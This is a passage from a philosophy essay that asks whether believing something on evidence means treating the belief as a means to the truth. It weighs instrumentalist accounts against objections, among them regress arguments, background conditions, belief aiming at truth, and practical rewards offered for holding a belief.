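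An instrumentalist can blame some of this oddness on the kind of means involved. Believing that the client can't afford the house would be part of achieving the end, as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata, rather than a step towards it. We are less used to saying "in order to" about means like these. But the oddness remains if we say "because" instead. It is natural to say that a pianist is playing a certain bar because he wants to play the whole sonata. If a colleague said that the agent thinks the client can't afford the house because she wants to know whether he can, however, we would take this as a criticism, as though she had wanted an answer so much that she jumped to one.

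### Attending to the rain

Maya is thinking about the rain and the picnic. She isn't thinking about herself, let alone about a belief she doesn't yet have. The philosopher David Godden makes a similar but more general point in the Syndicate symposium. When we work out what to believe, or defend a belief to someone else, we consult and cite what we believe, not our believing it. For example, Maya cites the rain, not her belief that it is raining.

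Godden argues against Bondy's view that reasons are mental states. Bondy replies with an example in which he sees very little coffee in the cupboard and concludes that he needs to buy more. He thinks this conclusion rests on his belief that he is nearly out of coffee, because a proposition is an abstract object and can't cause a belief. Perhaps Godden and Bondy are each partly right. Maya's belief that it's pouring may cause her belief about the picnic, although she is thinking only about the weather. But the end-in-view reading requires more than either of them does. Maya would have to think about believing something, and see believing it as a way of getting what she wants.

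An instrumentalist might reply that Nadia isn't thinking about her running either. She is looking at the clock and watching for the platform, and people doing something they are good at mostly attend to the world, not to themselves. The instrumentalist can also describe Maya's end without mentioning beliefs, by saying that she wants to know whether the picnic is off. People often have that sort of end in view, as the agent does when she opens the file.

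These are good points, but they help with the end more than the means. Nadia may not be thinking about her running, but she knows she is running and what it is for, and if the trains stopped she would look for another way to get to Leeds. Maya's means is supposed to be believing that the picnic is off, but it doesn't seem to her that she is using this belief for anything, or that she picked it from several possible ones.

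A single piece of news often supports several conclusions, which makes the problem worse. In the chapter on Kornblith, McGrath imagines learning that a family reunion in Kansas City on 10 August won't take place. He immediately has reason to believe both that he won't see his relatives then and that he won't be in Kansas City. If each belief were a means to the truth on a particular question, he would need one end about his relatives and another about his whereabouts, and he would need to see how each belief served its end. But he probably hadn't asked himself either question.

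### An answer that comes too late

Suppose Maya did think in the way the end-in-view reading describes. The second step in her thinking is that she would very probably have a true belief if she believed that the picnic was off. She can only know this by judging that the picnic is very probably off, which is what she was supposed to be working out. By the time she can see that the belief would serve her end, she has already answered her question without relying on that end.

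Nadia's case is different, because she could decide that running would get her to the train and still stay where she was.

The instrumentalist can answer that thinking something very probable isn't yet believing it. You can think it 90% likely that your team will lose and still have no settled opinion about the match. Whether to believe something may then depend on how much the truth matters to you compared with the danger of error, as it did for Ana and Ben. This reply has some force in doubtful cases. Hannah might well ask herself whether she is sure enough that the bank will be open, given that she could lose her home, and then she does have an end in view. But that end at most helps her decide whether to go from thinking it likely that the bank will be open to believing it. She also had to base her opinion that it was likely on her evidence, and the reply doesn't explain how she did that.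 In any case, Maya sees the rain and realises that the picnic is off without stopping to ask whether a very probable cancellation is enough.

McGrath notices a related difficulty in how Kornblith might explain our reasons for particular beliefs. If I have reason to care about having beliefs of a certain kind, this seems to give me a reason to *want* a particular belief, and wanting to believe something isn't believing it. McGrath thinks Kornblith can avoid this by starting from a reason to have beliefs of that kind, instead of a reason to want them. This may work for the reasons people have, but it doesn't help with Maya's train of thought. She begins by wanting a true belief and notices that a certain belief would probably be true. The natural next thought is that it would be good to have that belief.

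### Children

A small child who hears her father's key in the door has a good reason to believe he is home, and believes it for that reason. On the end-in-view reading, she wants a true belief about where he is and treats believing he is home as a way of getting one. That is a lot to expect of someone who may not yet be able to think about beliefs, or about the difference between true and false ones.

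An instrumentalist can correctly say that small children want to know things. A child who runs to the window to see whether her father's car is there has the end of finding out where he is, although she couldn't describe it as the end of having a true belief. But she treats going to the window as a means to this end, whereas the reading requires her to treat *believing* as a means.

Sylvan's idea is that a cat can treat a bird as prey without having the concept of prey. Perhaps a child can likewise treat believing as a means to the truth without having the concepts of belief, truth or means. If so, her behaviour should show it. A cat that treats a bird as prey stalks it when the cat is hungry or wants to play, and ignores it at other times. A child who treated believing that her father is home as a means to something she wanted should form the belief when she wanted to know and not when she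 didn't. But the sound of the key will convince her that he is home even if she is in the middle of a game and would much rather he stayed away until she had finished.

Someone who defends the reading could also restrict it to adults, and say that children respond to evidence without believing things for reasons in the full sense. This would be more plausible if adults formed such beliefs differently, but when the child's mother hears the key in the door from the next room, she seems to reach the same conclusion in the same way.

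### A belief about every belief

Bondy develops an objection by the philosopher Harvey Siegel that affects instrumentalism more widely. In Bondy's example, Jim badly wants a pizza. A sign on the nearby Pizza Meister said that it would close for two weeks for renovations, and only one week has passed. The work finished early and Pizza Meister is open, but Jim has no way of knowing this. He does know that Chez Pizza, which he likes almost as much, is open, and he can make only one more phone call before his rates go up. Calling Pizza Meister would get him a pizza, but it would be irrational because his evidence indicates that the call would fail. It would still be irrational if he believed, without good grounds, that the call would work. Bondy concludes that taking a means is rational only if the evidence makes it rational to believe that the means will serve the end.

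If epistemic rationality is a matter of taking the means to an end, the same condition applies to beliefs. For Maya, this has the following results:

1. It is rational for her to believe that the picnic is off only if it is also rational for her to believe (C) that believing this would give her a true belief about whether it is off.
2. But C is something to believe too. It is rational for her to believe C only if it is also rational for her to believe (D) that believing C would give her a true belief about whether C.
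3. It is rational for her to believe D only if it is also rational for her to believe a similar claim about D, and so on without end.

As Bondy notes, the end can be the same each time, for example having true beliefs and no false ones. The regress requires infinitely many beliefs about means.

Infinitists think that a belief can have an endless chain of reasons behind it, so long as a further reason is available whenever somebody asks for one. Bondy answers that the beliefs in this regress soon become too complicated for anyone to keep in mind, and that it is unclear what reason anyone could have for the distant ones. Coherentists hold that a chain of reasons may circle back on itself if the reasons belong to a large enough body of beliefs that support one another. Bondy replies that this chain never circles back, since each stage requires a new belief about the one before it.

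Foley's account avoids the regress in another way. He thinks that a belief is epistemically rational for a person if, after enough reflection, she would take it to do an acceptably good job of achieving the epistemic goal. So it is enough that she would reach this opinion on reflection, even if she now has no rational belief about means. Bondy objects that this ignores what people base their beliefs on. Miss Not's case illustrates the objection. She heard all the evidence at the trial, so on reflection she would presumably agree that believing Mansour guilty was a good way to believe the truth. Her belief would then be rational on Foley's account, even though she holds it because Mansour looks suspicious.

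Bondy also has a version of the objection that doesn't depend on regresses being bad. If we explain epistemic rationality as taking rational means to an end, and then explain rational means as those that it is epistemically rational to expect to work, we have used epistemic rationality to explain itself.

The instrumentalist's best answer to both versions is to change the condition. The transmission principle that Steglich-Petersen and Skipper adopt depends on how probable a person's evidence makes it that the means will help, not on what it is rational for her to believe about this. The principle fits the case of Jim just as well, because his evidence makes it unlikely that a call to Pizza Meister will get him a pizza. Similarly, *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) connects epistemic rationality with what a person's evidence supports rather than with what she has reason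 to believe. If Maya's evidence supports the claim that the picnic is off, believing it is a rational means to believing the truth on the matter. No further rational belief is needed, so the regress doesn't start.

Bondy anticipates something like this response and says that anyone who responds this way isn't a thoroughgoing instrumentalist, because something epistemic no longer depends on an end. That is true, but it isn't much of a problem for instrumentalists, who had already said that how likely the rain makes a cancellation doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Bondy himself has since come quite close to this position. In his later book, as the introduction to the Syndicate symposium explains, what is epistemically rational doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but whether we ought to believe what our evidence supports depends on whether we have reason to want the truth.

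So the regress isn't a serious problem for an account of which reasons people have, but it is for the end-in-view reading, which is about how people come to believe things. Maya has to actually think C, not just have evidence for it, because C is the second step in her reasoning to the conclusion that the picnic is off. She believes C because of the rain, which is an epistemic reason. If believing something for an epistemic reason always involves seeing the belief as a means to the truth, she must also think D, and so on, and she will never reach her conclusion about the picnic.

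The end-in-view reading requires Maya's belief about means to lead her to her conclusion, so it would hardly help to suggest that the further beliefs are tacit. We do have a huge number of tacit beliefs. Most of us believe that 4,012 is more than 4,011, for example, without ever having thought about it. But a belief that Maya has never thought about can hardly be a step in her thinking.

A more sensible suggestion is that beliefs like C are exceptions. When Maya sees the rain, she comes to believe directly that the picnic belief would be true, without needing any view about what believing C would do for her. This stops the regress. But C is more complicated than the belief that the picnic is off, since it is about both the picnic and a possible belief of hers. If seeing the rain can lead her to believe C without any end in view, it is hard to see why it can't lead her to believe that the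 picnic is off in the same way.

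## Whether the end can work in the background

Nadia was watching the clock as she ran, not thinking about Leeds, but being in Leeds by noon was still her end. An instrumentalist could similarly say that while Maya was thinking about the rain and the picnic, an end in the background made the rain her reason to conclude that the picnic was off. No instrumentalist seems to have published a reply to McGrath's 2025 article yet. But philosophers had already described four ways in which an end could stay in the background, and each suggests an answer.

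Whichever answer they choose, instrumentalists have to allow for the fact that Maya would still draw her conclusion if she stopped caring about the picnic. They also have to show that when she has a reason, she doesn't respond to it merely by luck. A hotel porter might hand an umbrella to every guest on the way out. Some guests want one, which is a good reason to give them one, but it isn't the porter's reason, because he would have done the same for anybody. If the rain gives Maya a reason only when she wants the truth about the picnic, and she would have responded to it anyway, she seems to be in the porter's position.

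### A part of the reason that nobody mentions

One answer extends the elliptical account of talk about reasons that Steglich-Petersen and Skipper defend. Maya's full reason would be the rain together with her reason to want the truth about the picnic, and she mentions only the rain because the rest is understood.

People do rely on things they leave unsaid. If I say that the bakery must be shut because it's Sunday, I am relying on its closing on Sundays. You can test this by telling me that it now opens on Sundays, since I will then take back my conclusion. The climber's end of staying alive passes the same test, because someone who didn't mind dying wouldn't be put off by the danger of a fall. But Maya won't take back her conclusion if you persuade her that the picnic no longer matters to her, so she doesn't seem to be tacitly relying on that end.

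Ellipsis is also a feature of conversation, and Maya, alone at the window, isn't talking to anyone. The instrumentalist needs the further claim that the end is an unspoken part of her thinking, which Steglich-Petersen and Skipper don't make.

An instrumentalist could admit that Maya bases her belief only on the part of her reason that she mentions. But part of a good reason is often not enough. Suppose a detective finds a size eleven boot print in the flower bed, which points to the gardener only because he wears size eleven. If she accuses him without any idea of his shoe size, she is jumping to a conclusion, even though the print is part of a good reason. Maya doesn't seem to be doing that. Her belief is very likely to be true given what she bases it on, whereas the detective's isn't. So if the rain is only part of Maya's reason, it is odd that the missing part makes no difference to how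 well she has reasoned.

### A condition for having a reason

Mark Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) offers a way to avoid this problem. Schroeder defends a Humean theory of reasons, on which our reasons to act depend on our desires. In his main example, there will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie loves dancing, so he has a reason to go that Bradley, who can't stand it, lacks. Schroeder says that Ronnie's reason is simply that there will be dancing. Many people would count Ronnie's desire to dance as at least part of his reason, but Schroeder treats it as a background condition, which explains why the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for him without being part of that reason.

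Philosophers often illustrate the difference with promises. If I promised to help you move house on Saturday, my reason to turn up is that I promised. I have this reason only on the condition that nobody forced me to promise, but it would be strange to list "nobody forced me" among my reasons for coming.

Schroeder thinks that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the fact helps explain why doing it would make her more likely to get something she desires. We can apply this to belief. Suppose Maya wants a true belief about whether the picnic is off. The rain helps explain why believing the picnic is off would be likely to give her a true belief. So the rain is her reason for believing this, and her desire for the truth is a background condition.

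This fits what goes on in Maya's mind much better. Schroeder uses background conditions to answer the complaint that Humean theories make people too self-absorbed. Gregory's discussion of the book explains that this complaint relies on the principle that someone who is reasoning well should be thinking about her reasons. If our desires were our reasons, we would have to think about our own desires whenever we reasoned well, which sometimes seems objectionable. If desires are only background conditions, Ronnie can reason well by thinking about the party. Likewise, Maya can reason well by thinking about the rain, without thinking about her beliefs, and the child who hears her father's key doesn't need the concept of belief.

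Not everyone accepts Schroeder's distinction. One reviewer of *Slaves of the Passions*, though sympathetic to Humean theories, resists his argument about what Ronnie's reason is. On the opposing view, whatever we need to explain why a fact is a reason is itself part of the reason. If that is right, Maya's end is part of her reason, and the instrumentalist again faces the problems of the elliptical account.

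Even if Schroeder is right, people who act for a reason usually keep track of its background conditions. If Ronnie stops liking dancing, he will no longer go to parties for the dancing. If I find out that you tricked me into my promise, I will no longer feel bound by it. Neither of us needs to have thought about the condition beforehand. But Maya carries on as before when she stops caring about the picnic.

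The instrumentalist can reply that a condition may matter even if the person doesn't keep track of it. A shopkeeper who can't tell forged banknotes from genuine ones accepts both in the same way, but only the genuine ones pay him. Perhaps Maya and her neighbour Tom, who doesn't care about the picnic, respond to the rain in exactly the same way, but only Maya believes something for a reason in doing so.

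This is consistent, but it makes Tom's knowledge hard to explain. He knows that the picnic is off just as well as Maya does. If believing for good reasons is part of how people come to know things, as McGrath suggests, the background-condition account could explain how Maya knows but not how Tom does, since on that account he has no reason to believe it. We could say that Tom knows because he responded correctly to good evidence. But Maya responded correctly to the same evidence, so this would explain her knowledge too, without any appeal to her end.

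An instrumentalist might say that Tom must have some end that the belief serves. Willoughby could call this an embedded goal. His example is a child playing his first game of chess against an adult. The child wants to win, and players who want to win should develop their pieces, castle and control the centre. On Willoughby's account, the child therefore has the goal of doing all this, even though he has never heard of castling. This goal can give him a reason to move a pawn to the centre. But if he moves it there because he likes the look of two pawns side by side, he makes the right move, though not for the reason his goal gave him. Tom isn't just lucky in this way, because he is responding to something that makes his belief likely to be true. But neither this nor an unknown goal shows that he is responding to the belief's usefulness.

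### Stopping at a red light

A driver sees a red light and brakes. Her reason for braking is that the light is red. The red light is a reason to brake because traffic lights prevent collisions, but she doesn't need to think about this. Someone who learned to drive without ever asking what traffic lights were for could still stop because the light was red.

Maya's end may be in the background in the way that road safety is. On this account, a norm requires us to believe what our evidence supports, and Maya conforms to it when she concludes from the rain that the picnic is off. Our ends matter only in explaining why anyone should follow the norm. This is source-instrumentalism, the version that Kornblith's and Willoughby's accounts most naturally lead to.

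John Rawls made a similar distinction about punishment in a 1955 article. A judge sends a man to prison because he robbed a bank, whereas we have prisons to protect people from crime. The judge can sentence him properly without considering what prisons are for, and she would be doing something rather different if she considered it afresh in every case.

The comparison with the red light works well when the end is missing. At three in the morning, with no other car for miles, the driver will probably still stop. We wouldn't think she had forgotten something, as we would if Nadia kept running after hearing that her meeting was cancelled. Similarly, someone who follows the norm about evidence will conclude that the picnic is off whether or not she cares about it. She isn't in the porter's position either, because the norm makes the rain count in favour of the belief, and she responds to the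 rain. The comparison also fits children, who can learn to stop at a red light long before they understand how accidents happen.

The drawback is that the end no longer helps to make the rain count. Côté-Bouchard points out that a norm can apply to people without giving them a genuine reason to follow it. A law that requires something of all adults applies to every adult, whether or not they have any reason to obey it. On the red-light account, the norm about evidence applies to both Maya and Tom, and their ends affect only whether they have a genuine reason to follow it. Côté-Bouchard thinks instrumentalists who use general rules to defend their view would do best to reject norm-instrumentalism, since the appeal of such rules is that they don't depend on anyone's ends in each particular case.

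McGrath would still ask whether the red-light account explains the reason Maya has today. He thinks that a reason to follow a general policy gives only a weak reason on any one occasion, and a reason of the wrong character. The philosopher Luis Oliveira suggested to him that the reason for each belief may instead come directly from whatever gives us a reason to want beliefs that fit the evidence, such as getting what we want in life. McGrath answers that not believing the truth about some matter might clearly be best for my goals overall. Even then, if I am considering the matter and can see that I have strong evidence, I still seem to have a strong reason to believe what it supports.

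Red lights also differ from rain in that they had nothing to do with stopping until someone made the rule, and the authorities could have chosen blue. Rain made people likely to call off picnics before there was any norm about belief, and no authority could have made sunshine evidence of a washout instead. A driver who brakes for a fallen tree across the road might be a better comparison. She needs no rule to connect the tree with braking, although there may well be one. So the norm has less to explain in Maya's case than the rule does at a red light. It is hard to see what the norm adds to the fact that the rain makes a cancellation very likely, except that we ought to believe accordingly.

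Willoughby describes an extreme case that separates the norm from its authority. He imagines a "Zen Boltzmann brain", which comes into existence by chance in empty space, with no body and none of our goals. He has no strong opinion about whether anything compels it to conform to epistemic norms, but he would bet that nothing does. An instrumentalist about authority can accept this. But suppose the brain notices that one experience always follows another, and so comes to expect the second when it has the first. This looks like believing something on the basis of evidence, although by hypothesis no end gives the norm any authority over the brain. If so, the ends that give the norm its authority aren't what enables anyone to believe on evidence.

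### Whether belief aims at the truth

The difficulty so far has been that people can lose an end and still believe on the basis of the evidence. That couldn't happen if the end came with belief. Many philosophers say that belief aims at truth, and some mean that having that aim is part of what it is to believe something.

David Velleman holds that believing something, unlike imagining it or supposing it for the sake of argument, involves "the aim of getting the truth value of that particular proposition right". Maya might imagine a sunny picnic for her own amusement, or suppose that the picnic is on so that she can work out how many sandwiches she would need, without thinking that it will take place. But she believes that it is on only if she regards this as true and is trying to regard it as true only if it is.

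Castro (2018), in *The Sources of Epistemic Normativity*, defends the similar view that to form a belief is to try to form a true one. This would explain why it is absurd to think "I believe that the picnic is on, but it isn't", yet fine to think "I'm assuming that the picnic is on, but it isn't". It would also explain why we usually settle whether to believe something by asking whether it is true. Castro argues that a mere rule that beliefs ought to be true wouldn't explain these facts, since people often do what they ought not to do. He also discusses the rival view that a norm of truth is part of the concept of belief.

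If belief aims at truth, Maya and Tom both have this aim when they conclude that the picnic is off, and so does Kelly when he concludes from a photograph that Russell was right-handed. None of them could then have the belief without the aim. And if forming a belief involves trying to get the truth, it is hardly luck that people respond to evidence. So the view seems to solve both of the problems facing the other accounts.

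Steglich-Petersen has long distinguished two ways of aiming at truth. Sometimes a person intends to find out the truth about something, but Steglich-Petersen thinks this covers only a small part of what we believe. On his view, the rest aims at truth only in the sense that evolved mechanisms outside our control regulate it.

If the aim is an intention, we are back with the end-in-view reading and its difficulties. If it belongs to a mechanism, it is hard to see how it could be part of Maya's reason. Willoughby suggests that evolution, biological or cultural, may have given us an appetite for following epistemic norms much as it gave us an appetite for calories. We can take the comparison further than he does. A child eats cake because it tastes sweet, not to get calories. Our ancestors' need for calories helps explain why she likes sweet things, since sweet food usually contains plenty of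 them, but she would eat a cake made with a calorie-free sweetener just as eagerly. Similarly, evolution may explain why Maya responds to evidence without its purposes being hers.

Kornblith has suggested that nature sets the standard for knowledge, since a species survives only if its ways of gathering information about its environment are reliable enough. McGrath replies that even if so, we can still ask whether we should care about meeting the standard, and whether the considerations relevant to it give us reasons for or against particular beliefs. We can ask the same about law and fashion, which also set standards that aren't up to us.

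In his account of why we may believe only what our evidence supports, Steglich-Petersen gives the aim a more modest role. He requires people to base a belief on adequate evidence, because a rule that required them only to have the evidence would allow Miss Not's belief. He compares a believer who aims at truth with someone queuing for a ride. If you are queuing to get a ride and know that you won't get one unless you stay until you reach the front, you must either stay or stop queuing for that purpose.

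The claim that people ought to base their beliefs on evidence doesn't explain what happens when they do. Someone queuing for a ride knows what the queuing is for, and will leave if the ride closes. Steglich-Petersen suggests that most people have at least a tacit belief that they need to rely on evidence, or a disposition to rely on it, and that this may be partly a product of evolution. But if it is only a disposition, saying that a person has it just means that they tend to respond to evidence, which is what the end was supposed to explain.

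On Castro's version, we try to believe truly, so the aim is more than a fact about our ancestors. But the same question arises. If Maya's trying to believe only what is true consists in letting the evidence settle what she believes, then the aim is just another description of how she responds to evidence. To explain her response, the aim would have to be something more, and there is no obvious sign of anything more when she looks out of the window.

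### Guessing and weighing

In 2003, David Owens raised two objections to the idea that belief has an aim. The first is that guessing aims at truth too. Someone who guesses the number of sweets in a jar is trying to get it right, but there is nothing wrong with guessing without evidence. So aiming at truth can't be what makes it wrong to believe without evidence.

Castro answers that beliefs aim to be non-accidentally true, which requires a belief to be true and to have some stronger connection with the fact that makes it true. A lucky guess fully succeeds as a guess, but a belief that is true by luck falls short. This aim also improves the account of basing. Miss Not's belief was true, so she would have achieved her aim if belief aimed only at truth. She falls short of Castro's aim because her belief had no such connection with Mansour's guilt. But this end is more demanding than those instrumentalists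 usually propose. It also comes close to simply requiring that people believe things for good reasons, in which case it can't explain what makes those reasons good.

Owens's second objection is that people can weigh their aims against one another. Suppose a quiz offers £100 for a right answer and takes away £50 for a wrong one. A contestant who isn't sure of the answer will ask whether a guess is worth the risk. She might hold back because she needs the money, or guess anyway because the audience is getting restless. Answering correctly is one of her aims, and others sometimes outweigh it. Belief doesn't seem to work like this. Maya would be happier if she thought the picnic was on, and she may care very little whether she is right. But she doesn't weigh the pleasure of a hopeful weekend against the value of the truth and find that the pleasure outweighs it. If the truth were really an aim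 of hers, we would expect her to be able to do this.

Steglich-Petersen replied in 2009 that people do weigh the aim of having a true belief against other things they want, as we can see from a wider range of decisions about belief. We often decide whether a question is worth pursuing and how much time to give it. Kelly can cover his ears before anyone tells him how the film ends, because he cares more about the suspense than about knowing. A manager may decide that another week of research would cost more than a mistake.

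This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can never weigh the truth against other goods. But these examples all concern what a person does about a question before she has enough evidence to settle it. Once Kelly has heard the ending from someone he trusts, he has nothing left to weigh. Other activities with their own aims are different. You can decide whether to play chess with your nephew, and you can also decide mid-game to let him win. But nobody seems able to see that the evidence is conclusive and then choose to believe the false answer.

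Perhaps reading is a closer comparison. You can choose whether to look at a road sign, but if you look at one in your own language, you can't help reading it. You had an aim in looking, which you could have weighed against keeping your eyes on the road, but you had no further aim in reading the words once you saw them. If belief is like this, Steglich-Petersen has shown that inquiry has an aim we can weigh, but the instrumentalist still lacks an aim for the step from the evidence to the belief.

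Castro discusses a related dilemma that he credits to Nishi Shah. If the aim is strong enough to explain why we consider only evidence when we deliberate about what to believe, then wishful thinking doesn't produce beliefs, because it is not very sensitive to the truth. That seems wrong, since people plainly believe many things because they want them to be true. If the aim is weak enough to allow for wishful thinking, it seems unable to explain why we consider only evidence. Castro replies that people who deliberate consider what they *take* to be evidence, which often isn't. A man who hopes for a promotion may sincerely treat a friendly nod from his boss as evidence that he will get one. So a weak aim can explain how we deliberate and still allow that he believes he will be promoted. This seems right about many wishful thinkers, but a weaker aim also explains less about people like Maya,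 who simply respond to good evidence.

### What the best version gives up

The view that belief aims at truth comes closest to giving instrumentalists what they want, because it places the same end in every act of believing. But on this view, epistemic reasons lose much of their force. Castro accepts this, holding that evidence gives us reasons only in the sense that etiquette or the rules of a game do, without the genuine authority people often think moral norms have. Steglich-Petersen also thinks that an aim present in all beliefs would be too weak to account for the force epistemic reasons sometimes have. He explains that force by our reasons to want the truth on particular questions, and Tom and Kelly lack such reasons.

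The view also makes the comparison between belief and action less attractive. Means-end reasons seemed unmysterious because we know what it is to have an end, act on it and give it up. Nadia, for example, stopped wanting to be in Leeds. We are much less familiar with an end that nobody could lack while believing anything, or set aside in favour of another.

The red-light version works best as an account of how people believe things for reasons. On this version, Maya responds only to the rain, which appears to be true. It correctly predicts that she will go on responding in the same way when she stops caring about the picnic, and it doesn't require her to have any views about her own beliefs. Unlike the background-condition account, it treats Maya and Tom alike. Its weakness is that it does this by leaving the end out of the explanation of how she comes to believe.

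The red-light version therefore gives up the claim that the rain is a reason for Maya's belief only because of an end. It keeps only the claim that our ends explain why we should care about following the evidence. McGrath already accepts most of that. He even thinks we have to look beyond epistemic reasons for a reason to follow epistemic norms in general. We can have moral reasons to be moral people, but it is far less clear what would count as a purely epistemic reason to be someone who follows the evidence.

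Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, argues that the value of truth explains some epistemic norms but not all of them. The others, which he calls basal norms, come from the proper working of the mechanisms by which we form and revise beliefs, whatever the truth is worth to us. If the norm by which Maya should conclude from the rain that the picnic is off is a basal norm, an instrumentalist could still explain why some questions deserve her attention and others don't, but would have to look elsewhere to explain her inference from the rain.

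## Beliefs that pay without evidence, and whether we can hold them for the pay

Kelly's examples suggest that instrumentalism gives people too few reasons for belief. Other examples suggest that it gives them too many, because a belief can serve someone's ends even if it is almost certainly false. These other examples also bear on McGrath's challenge. If someone offers you money to believe something, the belief is plainly a means to an end, so we can compare how people respond to such offers with how Maya responds to the rain.

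### One false belief for many true ones

In *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010), Bondy describes a student whose poor high school record is good evidence that she lacks academic ability. She believes in her ability anyway, and this gives her the confidence to study hard, do well in her exams and get into a good college, where she learns many interesting things. If her goal is to have many true beliefs and few false ones over the long run, believing in her ability is an excellent means to it, but the belief is still irrational on the evidence she has.

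Roderick Firth published the first version of this objection in 1981, and Selim Berker has since developed it. Gélineau discusses Berker's example of an atheist who applies to a religious foundation for a research grant. The grant would let him discover many important truths, but the foundation funds only people who believe in God, and he has concluded from the evidence that there is no God. If he came to believe in God, he would hold one belief that he now takes to be false and gain many true ones. Yet the grant gives him no epistemic reason to believe in God.

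Foley's version of the end is to have true beliefs and no false ones *now*. This deals with both cases, because their gains come later. Bondy replies with the case of Larry, who thinks he is infallible about a certain subject. Larry has made a few mistakes about it but has put them out of his mind. In this example, studies show that people who think themselves infallible about the subject have very many true beliefs about it and very few false ones, and that people who stop thinking so give up all their beliefs about it. Larry's false belief that he is infallible therefore enables him to hold a great many true beliefs now, but it is still irrational.

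In all three cases, a mistake on one question leads to true beliefs on others. An instrumentalist can exclude these gains by limiting the end to the question at hand, as Steglich-Petersen does. The student's end is then to have a true belief about whether she is academically able, and given her school record, believing that she is able is unlikely to achieve it. What she learns at college is irrelevant because it concerns other questions. Larry's other true beliefs don't help him to be right about whether he is infallible.

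Berker thinks restrictions like this are arbitrary. If true beliefs are worth having, why should we count only the truth of the belief itself, and not the truths it would lead to? Gélineau replies that the restriction looks arbitrary only if we think of true beliefs as utilitarians think of pleasure, as a good we ought to produce as much of as possible. Someone can reject that view of truth and still hold that beliefs are justified when they are formed in ways that tend to produce true beliefs.

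This is a good defence of many theories of justification, but it is less useful to an instrumentalist. Gélineau defends a view about which beliefs are justified, and says it isn't meant to explain why we should care about justification. Instrumentalists want to explain this by appealing to ends that we have real reason to pursue. Normally, if I have reason to pursue an end, I have reason to take any step that would help, however roundabout, and the transmission principle doesn't exclude roundabout means. The atheist has reason to want the truths his research would uncover, and believing in God would help him get them, so according to the principle he has a means-end reason to believe in God.

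Instrumentalists therefore have to accept that the atheist has this reason but deny that it is an *epistemic* one. They can say that an epistemic reason to believe something comes only from the end of being right about it, just as an economic reason comes only from economic ends. This is a fair way to use "epistemic", and it suits instrumentalists who think that people want the truth only on particular questions. They hold that nobody has the general end of believing truths, so the atheist does not have the end of increasing his total number of true beliefs.

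But even if the end is limited to having a true belief on one question, a belief can serve that end indirectly. Suppose a chemist's evidence makes it only 30% likely that her theory is correct. If she believes the theory, she will have the determination to finish a long experiment that would settle the matter. Otherwise she will give up and never know. Believing the theory now would therefore help her reach a true belief on this very question, whatever the answer turns out to be. Steglich-Petersen notes that suspending judgement may similarly prompt people to look for more evidence and so find the truth, but he sets this complication aside.

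To exclude the chemist's reason, he would have to add that a belief counts as a means only if it would itself be the true belief she is after. The account would then give the right results, but Berker's question would be harder to answer, because we usually have as much reason to do what would cause an end as to do what would be part of it. The added condition ensures that epistemic reasons depend on evidence, but it doesn't come from the general theory of means and ends.

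Instrumentalists who appeal to policies face a different version of the problem. Most whole numbers aren't prime, so a person who always concluded that a number wasn't prime would nearly always be right. She would also conclude that 7 isn't prime, which is absurd. Gélineau doubts that anyone's mind contains a process that does only this, and points out that the person could easily have tried dividing 7 by smaller numbers. A defender of policies can say that checking small numbers is a better policy. That is true, but it suggests that a policy gives the right results only if it requires people to follow the evidence in each case.

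### Hallie and the demon

In the cases so far, the end was at least to have true beliefs. McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, describe a case in which it isn't. Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her very badly, then threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She can believe this, and morally she clearly should, but she has no epistemic justification for doing so.

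McPherson and Plunkett argue against David Enoch, who thinks that a way of forming beliefs can be a source of epistemic justification because we can't do without it when we decide what to do. Their example is also a problem for any instrumentalist who says that an epistemic reason is just a means-end reason to believe something. Hallie has an extremely important end that she is certain to achieve by believing that the demon sings well, so by that definition she would have an overwhelming epistemic reason to believe it.

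The instrumentalist can reply that the relevant end is having a true belief about how the demon sounds, and that preventing torture is not an epistemic end. Hallie can hear that he doesn't sound like Ray Charles, so she wouldn't gain a true belief by believing that he does. Steglich-Petersen says much the same about rewards from billionaires and about Pascal's wager, in which the chance of heaven makes believing in God worthwhile. These benefits can make a belief practically rational, but they don't affect whether it is epistemically rational.

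This reply avoids saying that the threat gives Hallie an epistemic reason. But Steglich-Petersen has more difficulty saying what epistemic reason she has *against* believing that the demon sings well. On Steglich-Petersen's view, she has none unless she has some reason to want the truth about his singing, even though she has just heard him. Her belief can be at fault only because it breaks the rule that we may believe only what we have adequate evidence for. In a footnote to their chapter on instrumental reasons, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper say that practical reasons can make a belief without evidence permissible overall, but that something will still be defective about it. So they can agree with McPherson and Plunkett that she should form the belief and that there would be something wrong with it.

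Instrumentalists still have to explain why the case seems to involve two very different kinds of demand. McPherson and Plunkett think the case shows that ethical and epistemic demands differ in nature. Instrumentalists have to say that the demands differ only in the end they depend on, as a reason to save money differs from a reason to get fit.

### Dr. Fisch and the herring

If epistemic and practical reasons differ only in the end they serve, it should be possible to weigh a reward against the evidence. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think it is, and regard this as an advantage of instrumentalism. In their main example, an experienced fisherman called Dr. Fisch believes that the herring run will come early this year, because the winter has been mild. Bill, an eccentric billionaire, offers him $1 million to get himself to believe that it will come late. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper assume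 that Dr. Fisch can do this, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist. What does Dr. Fisch have most reason to believe?

Berker (2018) argues in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* that evidence and rewards are too different to combine. Suppose he offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of books in his office is odd, and $1,000 to believe that it is even. Given only the rewards, you may believe either, and it would be silly to suspend judgement, because you would get nothing. But if you had equally good evidence on both sides, you ought to suspend judgement. Berker says that the two kinds of consideration are "like oil and water", and he thinks that any rule for combining them would have to be artificial, designed to produce the verdicts we want.

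Steglich-Petersen and Skipper reply that this compares part of one reason with the whole of another. Suppose working overtime has a 50% chance of earning me a pay rise, and going home is 99% certain to give me more time with my family. I can't decide what to do from these percentages alone, because I also need to know how much the pay rise and the time with my family matter. Dr. Fisch's evidence about the winter is like one of the percentages, but Bill's offer, together with Dr. Fisch's reason to want the money, is a complete reason. A fair comparison has to include Dr. Fisch's reason to want the truth about the herring.

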